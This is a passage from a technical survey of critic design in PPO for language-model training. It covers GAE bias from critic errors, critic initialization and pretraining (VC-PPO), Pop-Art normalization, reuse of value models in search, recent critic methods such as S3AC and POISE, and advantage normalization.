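$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}e_{t+l}.$$

The first term depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as a baseline and does not bias the policy gradient. The sum contains the critic's errors at later positions, which the token can influence. If the critic's predictions are too low at those positions, continuing the response lowers the advantage.

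### Where the critic starts

The size and shape of the critic's first errors depend on its initialization. With zero weights, as in OpenAI's 2019 code, the initial error is minus the prompt's mean return. This error is constant along a response, as in the analysis above, except for real differences in value between tokens.

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value network from the reward model. Huang and colleagues did the same and note, citing Noukhovitch and colleagues, that this can improve the first gradients and reduce how far the policy drifts during training. It might also help with offsets, because the reward model already computes each prompt's offset. But the reward model's loss covers only the score at the end token, so its outputs on unfinished text are untrained. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs before the end token were almost always negative for all the policies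 and reward models they examined.

In their example, a 1-billion-parameter policy wrote a summary ending in "leave me alone?". The reward model's outputs after the last few tokens were:

| Token | Output after this token | Prediction error if the critic is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| me | −3.93 | 0.70 |
| alone | −1.83 | 2.10 |
| ? | 0.24 | 2.07 |
| End token | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The last column leaves out the small KL charges. A critic that starts as a copy of this model assigns about 2 points each to "alone" and the question mark. The output after "Be", the first token of the summary, was −4.87, so the critic's early predictions are far too low if the policy's expected score is near the final 0.65. The sum in the last formula is then negative for a token that continues the summary, which makes stopping look better than it is.

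The critic can also start from the supervised model with a new value head. The network then has useful features of the prompt but hasn't learned which of them predict the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues used 92,858 comparisons to teach the supervised model that connection when training their summarization reward models, and the critic would have to learn it again from returns. If the new head starts with random weights on the scale used for the reward head, rather than zeros, its first predictions are noise, with a standard deviation of about 1 when the features have roughly unit variance. Starting from the supervised model avoids the reward model's misleading pattern along the response but loses whatever the reward model had learned about offsets.

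### Pretraining the critic

The evidence on initialization is strongest for long reasoning, where the consequences are more serious. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. The model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and a program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. There is no KL penalty. When they ran standard PPO with $\lambda=0.95$ and a critic initialized from a reward model, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell.

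The checker scores only the final answer, so its reward doesn't favor short responses. Yuan and colleagues traced the shortening to the critic, which predicted lower values for earlier tokens. When values rise along the response, the prediction errors are positive. GAE adds up these errors from each token onward, so early tokens got the largest advantages. They conclude that this led the policy to favor early tokens and therefore produce shorter responses.

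The last step of this argument is incomplete, because a bonus that depends only on a token's position cancels in the expected gradient like any other baseline. The formula for changing errors explains the effect more directly. If the critic's predictions for unfinished text are below the true expected return, continuing leads to more states with values that are too low, while stopping brings the actual reward at once.

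Their first remedy is value pretraining. They freeze the policy, keep sampling responses from it and train only the critic on the actual returns:

```
load the starting policy and the initial critic
repeat until the critic's fit stops improving:
    sample prompts and let the frozen policy respond
    compute each response's return with lambda = 1
    update the critic toward these returns
save the critic, then start PPO
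```

Because the policy doesn't change during value pretraining, the mean return for each prompt stays fixed, and the critic can learn it before its errors affect policy updates. The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as the critic finding the right range and the slow stage as it learning which tokens are better than others. With a learned reward model, the critic would presumably also learn many of the differences between prompts during the slow stage, because a shared constant is easier to learn than a separate level for each prompt. After pretraining the critic, they no longer saw response length collapse.

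The second remedy, decoupled GAE, trains the critic with $\lambda=1$, so its targets are the actual returns, and keeps $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy to reduce noise. If the critic also used $\lambda=0.95$, the reward's direct weight in the target 1,000 tokens before the end would be about $5\times10^{-23}$, so early positions could learn about the reward only through the critic's predictions at later positions. Returns are noisier than GAE targets, but a regression can average the noise over many responses. The two remedies together are called Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

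The ablations used a context of 8,000 tokens. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), included for comparison, has no critic and uses a group baseline.

| Method | AIME, solved in one attempt | AIME, solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 76.6% |

With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME in one attempt, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The paper's introduction reports an improvement over PPO from 5.6% to 49.0%, which seems to combine results from two context lengths. With the same context length for both, the improvement is from 5.6% to 41.9%.

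Pretraining clearly matters in this setting, though the experiments don't completely isolate its effect. Yuan and colleagues write that removing either remedy causes a notable drop, but they report no run with decoupled GAE and without pretraining. When they varied the amount of pretraining, accuracy after 100 steps of PPO was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps. The drop from 30.1% to 25.1% could also be noise, since the test has only a few dozen problems and the 32-attempt results for 100 and 150 steps are almost the same.

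The evidence for a separate $\lambda$ is harder to interpret. With the critic at $\lambda=1$, the score was 34.3% with the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The run with $\lambda=1$ for both networks matches the run "without decoupled GAE" on three of the four reported measures, so the two may be the same run. If they are, the comparison shows that the *policy* benefits from a $\lambda$ below 1. It doesn't test a pretrained critic that also uses 0.95, which is the case the argument about decaying rewards addresses.

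Yuan and colleagues also claim that any value function can be used in the policy's advantages without adding bias. Their derivation correctly drops $V(s_t)$, because it is a baseline. But predictions for later states remain in the sum whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, and those predictions are how a constant error became a reward for stopping. At $\lambda=0.95$, the policy gradient is therefore unbiased only to the extent that the critic is accurate, which makes pretraining the critic more important.

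*VAPO* (2025), a later method for long reasoning, uses both remedies, again with $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets. It also attributes the collapse in length to initializing the critic from a reward model.

These results come from verifiable rewards, with no arbitrary offsets and every mean return between −1 and 1. With a learned reward model, the value head can have larger errors to correct, but the responses are often much shorter. Huang and colleagues trained summarizers successfully on responses of at most 53 tokens, with a critic copied from the reward model and $\lambda=0.95$ for both the policy and the critic. Value pretraining should help in RLHF for the same reason as in reasoning, but the AIME gains are weak evidence of how much.

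### When the normalization moves the target

Even a critic that has learned every offset becomes inaccurate if the reward's zero or scale changes. This happens when a project normalizes scores with statistics that it keeps updating. Suppose the running mean moves from 5 to 6 and the running standard deviation from 5 to 4, while the policy stays the same. The correct predictions for the toy prompts change as follows:

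| Prompt | Mean raw score | Correct value before | Correct value after | Error of an unchanged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

One global change has left A's prediction correct but made B's wrong by 0.5, which is ten times the new within-prompt spread of B's scores (0.05). Running statistics usually change more gradually, which gives the critic time to adapt. But per-batch statistics keep changing even if the policy doesn't. With 512 independent scores, the standard error of the batch mean is about 4% of the scores' standard deviation, and B's two scores differ by only 8% of that standard deviation.

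There is an exact way to prevent this. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, introduced Pop-Art, which rescales the last layer of the value network whenever the statistics change. Write the normalized prediction as $g(s) = w^\top h(s) + c$, where $h(s)$ contains the features from the layer below, and the prediction in original units as $V(s) = \sigma g(s) + \mu$. When the statistics change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the new weights and bias are

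$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad c' = \frac{\sigma c + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

Substituting these gives

$$\sigma'\big(w'^\top h(s) + c'\big) + \mu' = \sigma\big(w^\top h(s)+c\big)+\mu,$$

so the prediction in original units stays the same for every input. In the example, each normalized prediction becomes $1.25g - 0.25$. This leaves A at 1 and moves B from −1 to −1.5, as the table requires.

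The method was developed for Atari games, where rewards vary widely in size. An earlier agent had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost worth 1,600 points in Ms. Pac-Man counted the same as scoring one point in Pong. Clipping changes the objective, and van Hasselt and colleagues wanted stable training without that change. They also note that in plain gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used the method on a benchmark of 30 tasks with an actor-critic agent, a design closer to PPO.

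Pop-Art normalizes the critic's targets and leaves the rewards alone. In RLHF, this would keep the critic's training scale steady without changing the balance between the score and the KL penalty. If a project instead normalizes the scores themselves and adds the KL penalty afterwards, as PPO-max does, Pop-Art's update corrects the part of the prediction that comes from scores but wrongly rescales the part that comes from the KL penalty. In both cases, the critic must still learn the offsets itself, and Pop-Art only stops a change in the statistics from undoing what the critic has learned.

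Huang and colleagues don't list such a correction among their 25 implementation details for the summarization recipe. Because the reward bias is fixed before PPO, the recipe needs one only if a project turns on the optional reward whitening.

### Reusing a trained critic

Most projects discard the critic after PPO, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used it to guide text generation. Their method builds a tree of possible continuations and uses the critic's values to decide which branches to explore. For a token $a$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, they compute

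$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the token's KL charge if the response continues. The addition makes sense only if both terms are in the same units. Reward whitening breaks this, because it divides the rewards by a different number in every batch, and the critic learns values on a scale that nobody knows afterwards. In the earlier example of 50-token responses with a score of 2, whitening multiplied rewards by about 3.6. Adding a raw KL charge to such a critic's value would make the charge count for less than a third of what it did in training.

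A fixed gain and bias is easier to handle because developers can save the two numbers with the model. Whitening has no single number to save, so Liu and colleagues turned it off when they retrained policies for controlling sentiment and reducing toxicity. For a chatbot trained with whitening, they used the critic's value alone in place of $Q$. This drops the KL penalty from the search and, they note, increases the risk of exploiting the reward model.

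Liu and colleagues also had to change the starting value of unexplored branches. Standard tree search sets it to 0, but values from their critics could be in the tens. Once the search found one branch with a value that high, it hardly tried the others, and the method became little better than always choosing the most likely token. They attribute the large values to implementation choices in PPO, but a prompt offset of 10, like A's, would have the same effect. They solved the problem by starting each unexplored branch at the critic's value for its parent, which already includes the offset.

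## How well do learned critics track differences between prompts in practice?

Critics trained on reasoning problems learn which prompts are hard. At 35 billion parameters, a critic supported stable training with only one response per prompt, while two methods with batch-wide baselines broke down. Critics are much worse at tracking how the chance of success changes partway through a response. The evidence comes from five papers published in 2026, all of which use verifiable rewards, so a prompt's mean reward reflects its difficulty and contains no arbitrary offset.

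### One response per prompt at 35 billion parameters

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *S3AC* that their critic's values tracked the differences between prompts. They trained models of 1.5 to 397 billion parameters on mathematics, science and other reasoning tasks, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their method, also called S3AC, pretrains a critic and trains it on actual returns, as VC-PPO does. To test the critic as a baseline, they froze a 35B policy and its critic, recorded the critic's value for each prompt before the first token, and compared these values with the mean return of independently sampled responses.

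A failed response earns −1, so its advantage is roughly $-1-V$, where $V$ is the critic's value estimate. If the policy almost never solves a prompt, $V$ is near −1 and a failure has an advantage near zero. If it solves a prompt 90% of the time, $V$ is 0.8 and a failure has an advantage of −1.8. Among failures longer than 20,000 tokens, S3AC's mean advantage was close to zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones throughout the response. A batch-mean baseline would give all these failures the same advantage.

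The table compares average benchmark scores. REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE have no critic and use batch statistics, and GRPO-X is a modern variant of GRPO.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Baseline | 35B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch mean | 70.4 | 40.4 | 25.0 |
| FlashREINFORCE | 1 | Batch mean | 67.4 | 36.0 | 30.4 |
| S3AC | 1 | Critic | 80.9 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
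| GRPO-X | 8 or 16 | Group mean | 76.4 | 42.7 | 29.5 |
| S3AC | 8 or 16 | Critic | 80.5 | 43.3 | 31.4 |

The 35B scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect how badly both batch-mean methods declined after their early gains. S3AC kept most of its gains through 1,600 updates. After REINFORCE++ collapsed, its average training reward was −0.87, so fewer than 7% of its responses were correct. On R1-Distill-1.5B, however, FlashREINFORCE finished slightly ahead of S3AC, so a batch-mean baseline doesn't always fail.

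The 10.5-point gap at 35B does not come only from a better baseline, because S3AC also uses its critic to choose prompts of intermediate difficulty before generating responses. In a separate pair of runs, with half as many responses per batch, S3AC scored 76.9 with this selection and 74.4 without it. Selection therefore seems to account for part of the gap, but S3AC without it was still 4 points ahead of REINFORCE++. The critic also gives each token its own advantage, and no run separates the effect of this from the benefit of a baseline for each prompt. A run that used only the critic's initial value, as a single baseline for the whole response, could separate them. Shen and colleagues did not systematically check how much results vary across training seeds.

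### How much variance can a critic explain?

A common summary of a critic's accuracy is its explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

The score is 1 if the critic's predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the same value. Near the end of training, S3AC's critics scored between 0.31 and 0.45 on the 1.5B models. At 35B, the critic scored 0.37 with eight responses per prompt and 0.67 with one.

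These figures depend on the mix of prompts as well as on the critic. Take a baseline that equals each prompt's exact success probability $p(x)$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over prompts. Its explained variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(p(x)\big)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

If the policy solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, this equals 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. If it solves every prompt 50% of the time, the explained variance is zero, although the baseline is still perfect. This may explain why the 35B critic did worse with eight responses per prompt. Those runs discard prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and these are the prompts with the most predictable outcomes. (A critic can exceed the limit later in a response, because its input then includes part of the solution.)

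The critic's pretraining data also affected its accuracy. Only 5.0% of the initial 35B policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for a later policy, so a critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses gets few examples of correct long responses. Adding responses from policies of different strengths made the critic more accurate early in training, and the final policy scored 80.8 instead of 79.9. The broader dataset was also five times as large, so its size may explain part of the improvement.

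A second problem was the new value head. It has 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Initializing it with smaller weights cut the early value loss from 0.72 to 0.45, although most of that difference had disappeared by the end of pretraining.

### Across responses and within them

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked at what critics predict partway through a response. They took 64 responses from a PPO-trained Qwen3-4B-Base model, stopped each one at 19 points, and sampled between 128 and 256 continuations from each point to estimate the real chance of success. This chance often jumped between neighboring points while the critic's prediction barely moved, a problem they call value flattening.

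During training, the critic's average prediction for a response became better at separating correct responses from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each response. The critic's squared error splits along the same lines. Write $v_t$ for the prediction at position $t$, $q_t$ for the true value and bars for averages over the response:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-q_t)^2 = (\bar v-\bar q)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t\big[(v_t-\bar v)-(q_t-\bar q)\big]^2.$$

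An unlearned prompt offset increases the first term and flattening increases the second, so a flat critic can still be a good baseline for each prompt. But the separation between responses is only indirect evidence of this, because it combines differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the critic has the same target $R$, the final reward, at every token, which gives

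$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

They describe the last term as an implicit penalty on variation. The identity is correct, but it can't explain the flattening by itself, because averaged over enough responses, the squared error is lowest when every prediction equals the true expected return, even if that return varies sharply. The flattening must then come from limited data and from how the network generalizes, which their second explanation addresses. Neighboring states share nearly all their tokens, so they produce similar gradients, and training on one position also moves the predictions at nearby positions.

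Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, plus a fourth at 95% for long responses. Compared with ordinary PPO, it raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6 to 45.6 for the 4B model and from 48.5 to 50.5 for the 8B model. GRPO scored 39.3 and 47.9, respectively. The large gain at 4B is partly due to a weak starting point, since ordinary PPO was behind GRPO there. Training at three random positions scored 36.6, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so the choice of positions also matters a great deal.

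### Critics that reason and critics that classify

Two other papers change the form of the critic's prediction. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a generative critic, which writes out some reasoning before it rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. They first compared it with ordinary critics on a fixed policy. Ordinary critics had similar errors at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but their errors varied sharply across ten random seeds. Generative critics had lower errors at every size, and larger ones did better. The mean squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.053 on problems like those in training, and from 0.058 to 0.030 on science questions from another benchmark.

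The gain in the trained policy was smaller. With the generative critic, the policy averaged 51.9 on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run, compared with 50.9 across three runs of VC-PPO and 50.0 across three runs of GRPO. These experiments also provide little evidence about prompt baselines, because the generative critic never predicts a value before the first token. That value is instead the mean reward of eight responses. The critic's instructions also include the policy's recent average reward, so the critic doesn't have to learn the global mean.

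*Start Classifying* (2026) keeps an ordinary critic but trains it with classification instead of squared-error regression. The method, HL-Gauss PPO, divides the range of possible values into 101 bins. The critic assigns a probability to each bin, and its training target spreads the observed return over neighboring bins with a Gaussian curve. PPO then uses the mean of the predicted distribution as $V$, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

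On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%. A simpler critic that classifies each return as success or failure scored 15.5%, and a critic that puts the whole target in a single bin scored 14.9%. The way the target spreads over bins therefore seems to matter, since classification alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The researchers sampled 64 responses to each AIME 2024 problem and excluded problems where the responses were all correct or all wrong. Rewards were 1 or 0 and $\lambda$ was 1, so each advantage is the reward minus the prediction, and the average predictions can be calculated from the advantages.

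| Critic | Mean advantage, wrong responses | Mean advantage, correct responses | Mean prediction, wrong | Mean prediction, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.60 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| HL-Gauss | about −0.46 | 0.46 | about 0.46 | 0.54 |

The HL-Gauss critic separates correct from wrong responses by 0.08, less than the old critic's 0.18. The improvement is mainly in the overall level of its predictions, which had been too high. A direct test on partial solutions whose true chance of success was below one half supports this, as the Brier score, a measure of squared error, fell from 0.296 to 0.121.

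*Start Classifying* treats equal advantages for successes and failures as a sign of a healthy critic. That is only right when half of the responses succeed. A critic with the correct average satisfies

$$\bar p\,\bar A_{\text{correct}} = (1-\bar p)\,\big|\bar A_{\text{wrong}}\big|,$$

so the old critic's ratio of 2.6 would be correct for a success rate of 72%. An overestimate shared by all prompts is also the easiest kind of error to fix, because subtracting one constant removes it. The result is therefore better evidence for calibration than for tracking individual prompts.

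### Reading the baseline from the policy

A critic is usually a second large network. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a probe, a linear regression on the policy's hidden states and its uncertainty about the tokens it wrote. Hidden states are the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes text, and earlier research had found that they contain information about how hard a problem is and whether an answer is correct.

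These inputs depend on the response, so using them as the baseline for that same response would bias the gradient. The method, POISE, avoids this with two responses per prompt:

```
sample two responses, y1 and y2, to the same prompt
baseline for y1 = probe(hidden states and uncertainty from y2)
baseline for y2 = probe(hidden states and uncertainty from y1)
update the policy with reward minus baseline
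then train the probe to predict each response's reward from the other's inputs
```

When Choi and colleagues computed each response's baseline from that response's own states, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7. This biased version also used one response per prompt, so the bias is not the only difference between the runs, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to anything else.

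Two models were trained on 92,000 prompts from six areas, with the same compute budget for each method. DAPO is a version of GRPO that skips prompts whose responses all get the same reward.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE Leave One Out | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The most informative comparison is between POISE and REINFORCE Leave One Out, because both draw two responses and differ mainly in the baseline. POISE uses a prediction in place of the other response's reward, and it scored about 1.6 points higher on each model. In the mathematics experiment, POISE scored 50.1 and PPO with a full critic scored 49.3. A probe that used only the prompt's hidden states, with one response per prompt, scored 47.5.

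Choi and colleagues also found no decline in the probe's accuracy as the policy changed during training. Every 40 steps, they compared its predictions with the mean reward of eight new responses per prompt.

### What a baseline for each prompt costs

A group mean needs no extra network, but it uses up responses. With a fixed budget of $B$ responses, drawing $m$ per prompt leaves only $B/m$ different prompts in the batch. Choi and colleagues show what this does to the gradient estimate when the baseline itself is fixed:

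$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b.$$

$\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the gradient across responses to the same prompt, and it depends on how good the baseline is. $\Sigma_b$ measures how much the expected gradient differs between prompts, and neither offsets nor baselines affect it. Sampling more responses to one prompt reduces the noise from $\Sigma_w$ but gives no new information about other prompts. In a test with equally good baselines, eight responses per prompt gave a noisier gradient than one response to each of eight times as many prompts. The difference was larger when the prompts came from several areas.

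The toy prompts A and B put numbers on this trade-off. Suppose the budget is eight responses and each prompt in the batch is A or B at random. $\Sigma_b$ then contributes 0.065 per prompt, and the total variance of the gradient estimate is:

| Baseline | Prompts × responses | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 8 × 1 | 0.79 |
| Reward of the other response to the prompt | 4 × 2 | 0.049 |
| Critic that is off by 1 on every prompt | 8 × 1 | 0.039 |
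| Exact mean for each prompt | 8 × 1 | 0.008 |
| Exact mean for each prompt | 1 × 8 | 0.065 |

Here, a critic works better than sampling pairs of responses as long as its typical error is below about 1.1. Both work far better than the global mean, because the offsets between prompts are large enough that an accurate baseline helps more than extra prompts.

Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), by Xu and Ding, uses a third approach. It keeps a table of running value estimates, one for each prompt, and updates an estimate whenever training returns to that prompt. Each visit requires only one response, and the table takes almost no memory. But Choi and colleagues point out that the table has no information about prompts the policy hasn't tried, so SPO first samples responses to every prompt offline. In the summarization setup of Huang and colleagues, sampling eight responses per post offline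 would nearly double the number of responses required for training.

A critic can supply the missing starting values. S3AC does this when it selects prompts. If a prompt has had $S$ successes in $N$ attempts, and the critic's initial value corresponds to a success probability of $p_c$, the combined estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{S+3\,p_c}{N+3}.$$

For a new prompt, the formula gives just the critic's estimate. After three attempts, the observed results have as much weight as that estimate. The counts shrink gradually, so older results matter less. Shen and colleagues use the formula only for selection, but it could also serve as a baseline.

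A critic's overhead depends on whether one counts arithmetic operations or measures running time. For a policy with $P$ parameters that processes $T$ tokens, Shan and colleagues count $10PT$ operations for generating text, computing probabilities and training. A critic of the same size adds $8PT$, or 80%. S3AC took only 27–40% more time per update than GRPO-X, probably because generating text token by token is slow and an ordinary critic generates none.

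| Source of the baseline | Responses per prompt | Extra memory | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 8 or 16 in these experiments | None | None per response, but fewer prompts per batch |
| Critic | 1 or more | A second network, often as large as the policy | 80% more arithmetic, or 27–40% more time in S3AC |
| Generative critic | 8 in the experiments | A second network as large as the policy | 2.1 times the arithmetic of PPO |
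| Probe on hidden states | 2 | A small linear model | Negligible |
| SPO's table | 1 | A running estimate for each prompt | Offline responses to every prompt |

### From difficulty to arbitrary offsets

With a learned reward model, a wrong baseline can distort advantages far more than in these experiments. When rewards are 0 and 1, the batch mean lies between them, so correct answers get a positive advantage, wrong answers get a negative one, and the baseline's error can't exceed 1. If the batch mean is 0.5 and the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, the expected squared advantage is 2.8 times as large as with an exact baseline. For prompt A, the global mean of 5 makes it 26 times as large, and for prompt B 626 times. The global mean also gives one of the two responses to each prompt an advantage with the wrong sign. If batch-mean baselines can fail even with verifiable rewards, the case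 for a separate baseline for each prompt should be stronger in RLHF.

It is less certain whether a critic can learn that baseline equally well. Offsets stay fixed while the policy changes, and a single response can give a good estimate of a large offset. Prompt A's responses score 11 or 9, so either score is within 1 of its mean of 10, whereas a single success or failure is a poor estimate of a success rate. A table like SPO's might therefore need only one offline response per prompt in RLHF, rather than the eight assumed above.

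The methods that rely on the policy's knowledge are harder to transfer. A policy's hidden states contain information about difficulty because the policy has to solve the problem, but solving it doesn't require knowing the offset that a particular reward model adds to a prompt's rewards. A probe could still learn the offset if the offset depends on features such as the prompt's topic or length. Probing the reward model's hidden states might work better, since that model computes the offset. Choi and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to graded and noisier rewards.

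A fixed output scale is also a problem when scores vary widely between prompts. A generative critic that rates from 0 to 10 would need steps of about 1.1 to cover the scores of both toy prompts, but B's two responses differ by only 0.4. The HL-Gauss critic can predict values between its bins, but developers would have to choose a range that covers every prompt's offset.

Explained variance would also be misleading here, because large offsets dominate it. On the toy prompts, a critic could have an explained variance of 0.90, well above S3AC's 0.67, and still have a typical error of 1.4. An error of that size is enough to give both responses to either prompt an advantage of the same sign.

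A more useful measurement for RLHF would follow S3AC's test with a frozen policy and critic. Researchers could sample several responses to each held-out prompt, compare their mean score with the critic's initial value, and divide the error by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. An error of half a standard deviation, for example, would increase the expected squared advantage by 25%.

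## Should advantages be normalized across the batch as well?

Once a critic has removed most of each prompt's offset, normalizing the advantages mainly controls how far each update moves the policy, which the optimizer already partly controls. Normalization makes little difference in most published comparisons. It does the most harm when nearly all responses in a batch earn the same reward, because it then divides by a standard deviation close to zero.

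### What normalization does to an update

Advantage normalization comes after the critic and GAE, just before the policy update:

```
compute the token rewards, including the KL penalty
values = critic's prediction at every token
advantages, returns = GAE(rewards, values)
advantages = (advantages - mean(advantages)) / std(advantages)
update the policy with the clipped objective
update the critic toward the returns
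```

Many codebases compute the mean and standard deviation of the advantages over each minibatch instead of the whole batch. Only the policy loss uses the normalized advantages, and the critic still learns to predict returns on their original scale.

With an exact critic, the advantages are 1 and −1 for toy prompt A, and 0.2 and −0.2 for toy prompt B. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.72, so normalization turns them into ±1.39 and ±0.28, which leaves A's advantages five times as large as B's.

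Multiplying every token reward by 10, including the KL penalties, makes all advantages ten times as large once the critic has adapted. Their standard deviation also becomes ten times as large, so dividing by it leaves the policy's loss unchanged. Without normalization, plain gradient descent would take steps ten times as long. The division doesn't change the balance between the score and the KL penalty, because they have already been added together.

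Subtracting the mean does almost nothing if the critic is exact, because the advantages then average about zero. If the critic is wrong, the effect depends on whether all prompts share the error:

| Critic | Advantages on A | Advantages on B | A after subtracting the mean | B after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too low on both prompts | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
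| 1 too low on A, exact on B | 2 and 0 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 1.5 and −0.5 | −0.3 and −0.7 |

The batch mean is 0.5 in both rows. In the first row, subtracting it removes the critic's error completely. In the second, subtracting it shifts part of the error on A to B, whose better response now has a negative advantage.

### How much does Adam already do?

Most teams train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square, and takes the step

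$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}, \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient is ten times as large, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both grow tenfold and the step stays the same. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, note that AdamW and Muon, another popular optimizer, make updates largely invariant to the size of the gradient. They therefore compare algorithms by the direction of their gradients. So a reward scale that stays constant hardly affects the policy's steps, with or without normalization.

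Adam can't replace normalization completely, because it adapts slowly. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, $v$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates, so a batch with unusually large advantages still gets a larger step. Normalization gives every batch's advantages the same standard deviation. The raw scale also matters if the code clips long gradients to a fixed length before Adam uses them. If a method applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the policy's loss, normalization changes the penalty's strength relative to the reward, as score whitening does.

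*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that normalizing by minibatch relies on noisy statistics when the minibatches are small. For $n$ independent and roughly normal values, the sample standard deviation has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 12% for 32 values and 2% for 1,024.

Zheng and colleagues, who used minibatches of 32 and a learned reward model, recommend controlling the rewards instead of the advantages because the clipping limits for advantages are harder to tune. In their runs, strictly clipping the advantages worked much like clipping the rewards. They also cite Andrychowicz and colleagues, who found that normalizing advantages didn't significantly improve results in games.

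### REINFORCE++ and the case for batch statistics

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the critic and relies on normalization instead. The basic variant needs only one response per prompt. It starts with the full return $G_t$ as each token's advantage, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Without a KL penalty, this gives the toy responses the same values as whitening their scores did. The second variant, REINFORCE++ with baseline, samples several responses per prompt and subtracts their mean reward before normalizing across the batch. With exact group means, the toy advantages are ±1.39 and ±0.28, the same as with an exact critic.

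Their main argument is against GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of a small group. An unusually high reward also raises the standard deviation that divides it. In a group of $N$ responses, no normalized advantage can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 1.7 for four responses and 2.6 for eight, but 32 for a batch of 1,024. Hu and colleagues make the bias precise by writing each reward as $r_i=\theta+\epsilon_i$, with a true baseline $\theta$ and normally distributed noise $\epsilon_i$. If $D$ is the standard deviation of the group, the expected advantage is

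$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid\epsilon_i] = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\,\epsilon_i\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1D\,\Big|\,\epsilon_i\Big].$$

The last factor depends on $\epsilon_i$, so the normalized advantage isn't proportional to the true one. As $N$ grows, $D$ approaches a constant and this distortion disappears.

The proof is a good reason to estimate the *scale* from a large batch, but a weaker reason to estimate the *mean* that way, because it assumes a single baseline $\theta$ for all rewards, and each prompt in a batch has its own. The mean of a large batch converges to the global mean, and with that baseline prompt B needed 625 responses for a usable gradient. The one-response variant is therefore nearly unbiased but can still be very noisy.

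The results are mixed but mostly favorable:

| Test | Reward in training | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, chat | Learned reward model | 46.8 | 46.7 (one response per prompt) |
| Knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, average | Automatic check | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2024, after training on easier mathematics | Automatic check | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| MATH-500, after the same training | Automatic check | 73.0 | 72.0 |
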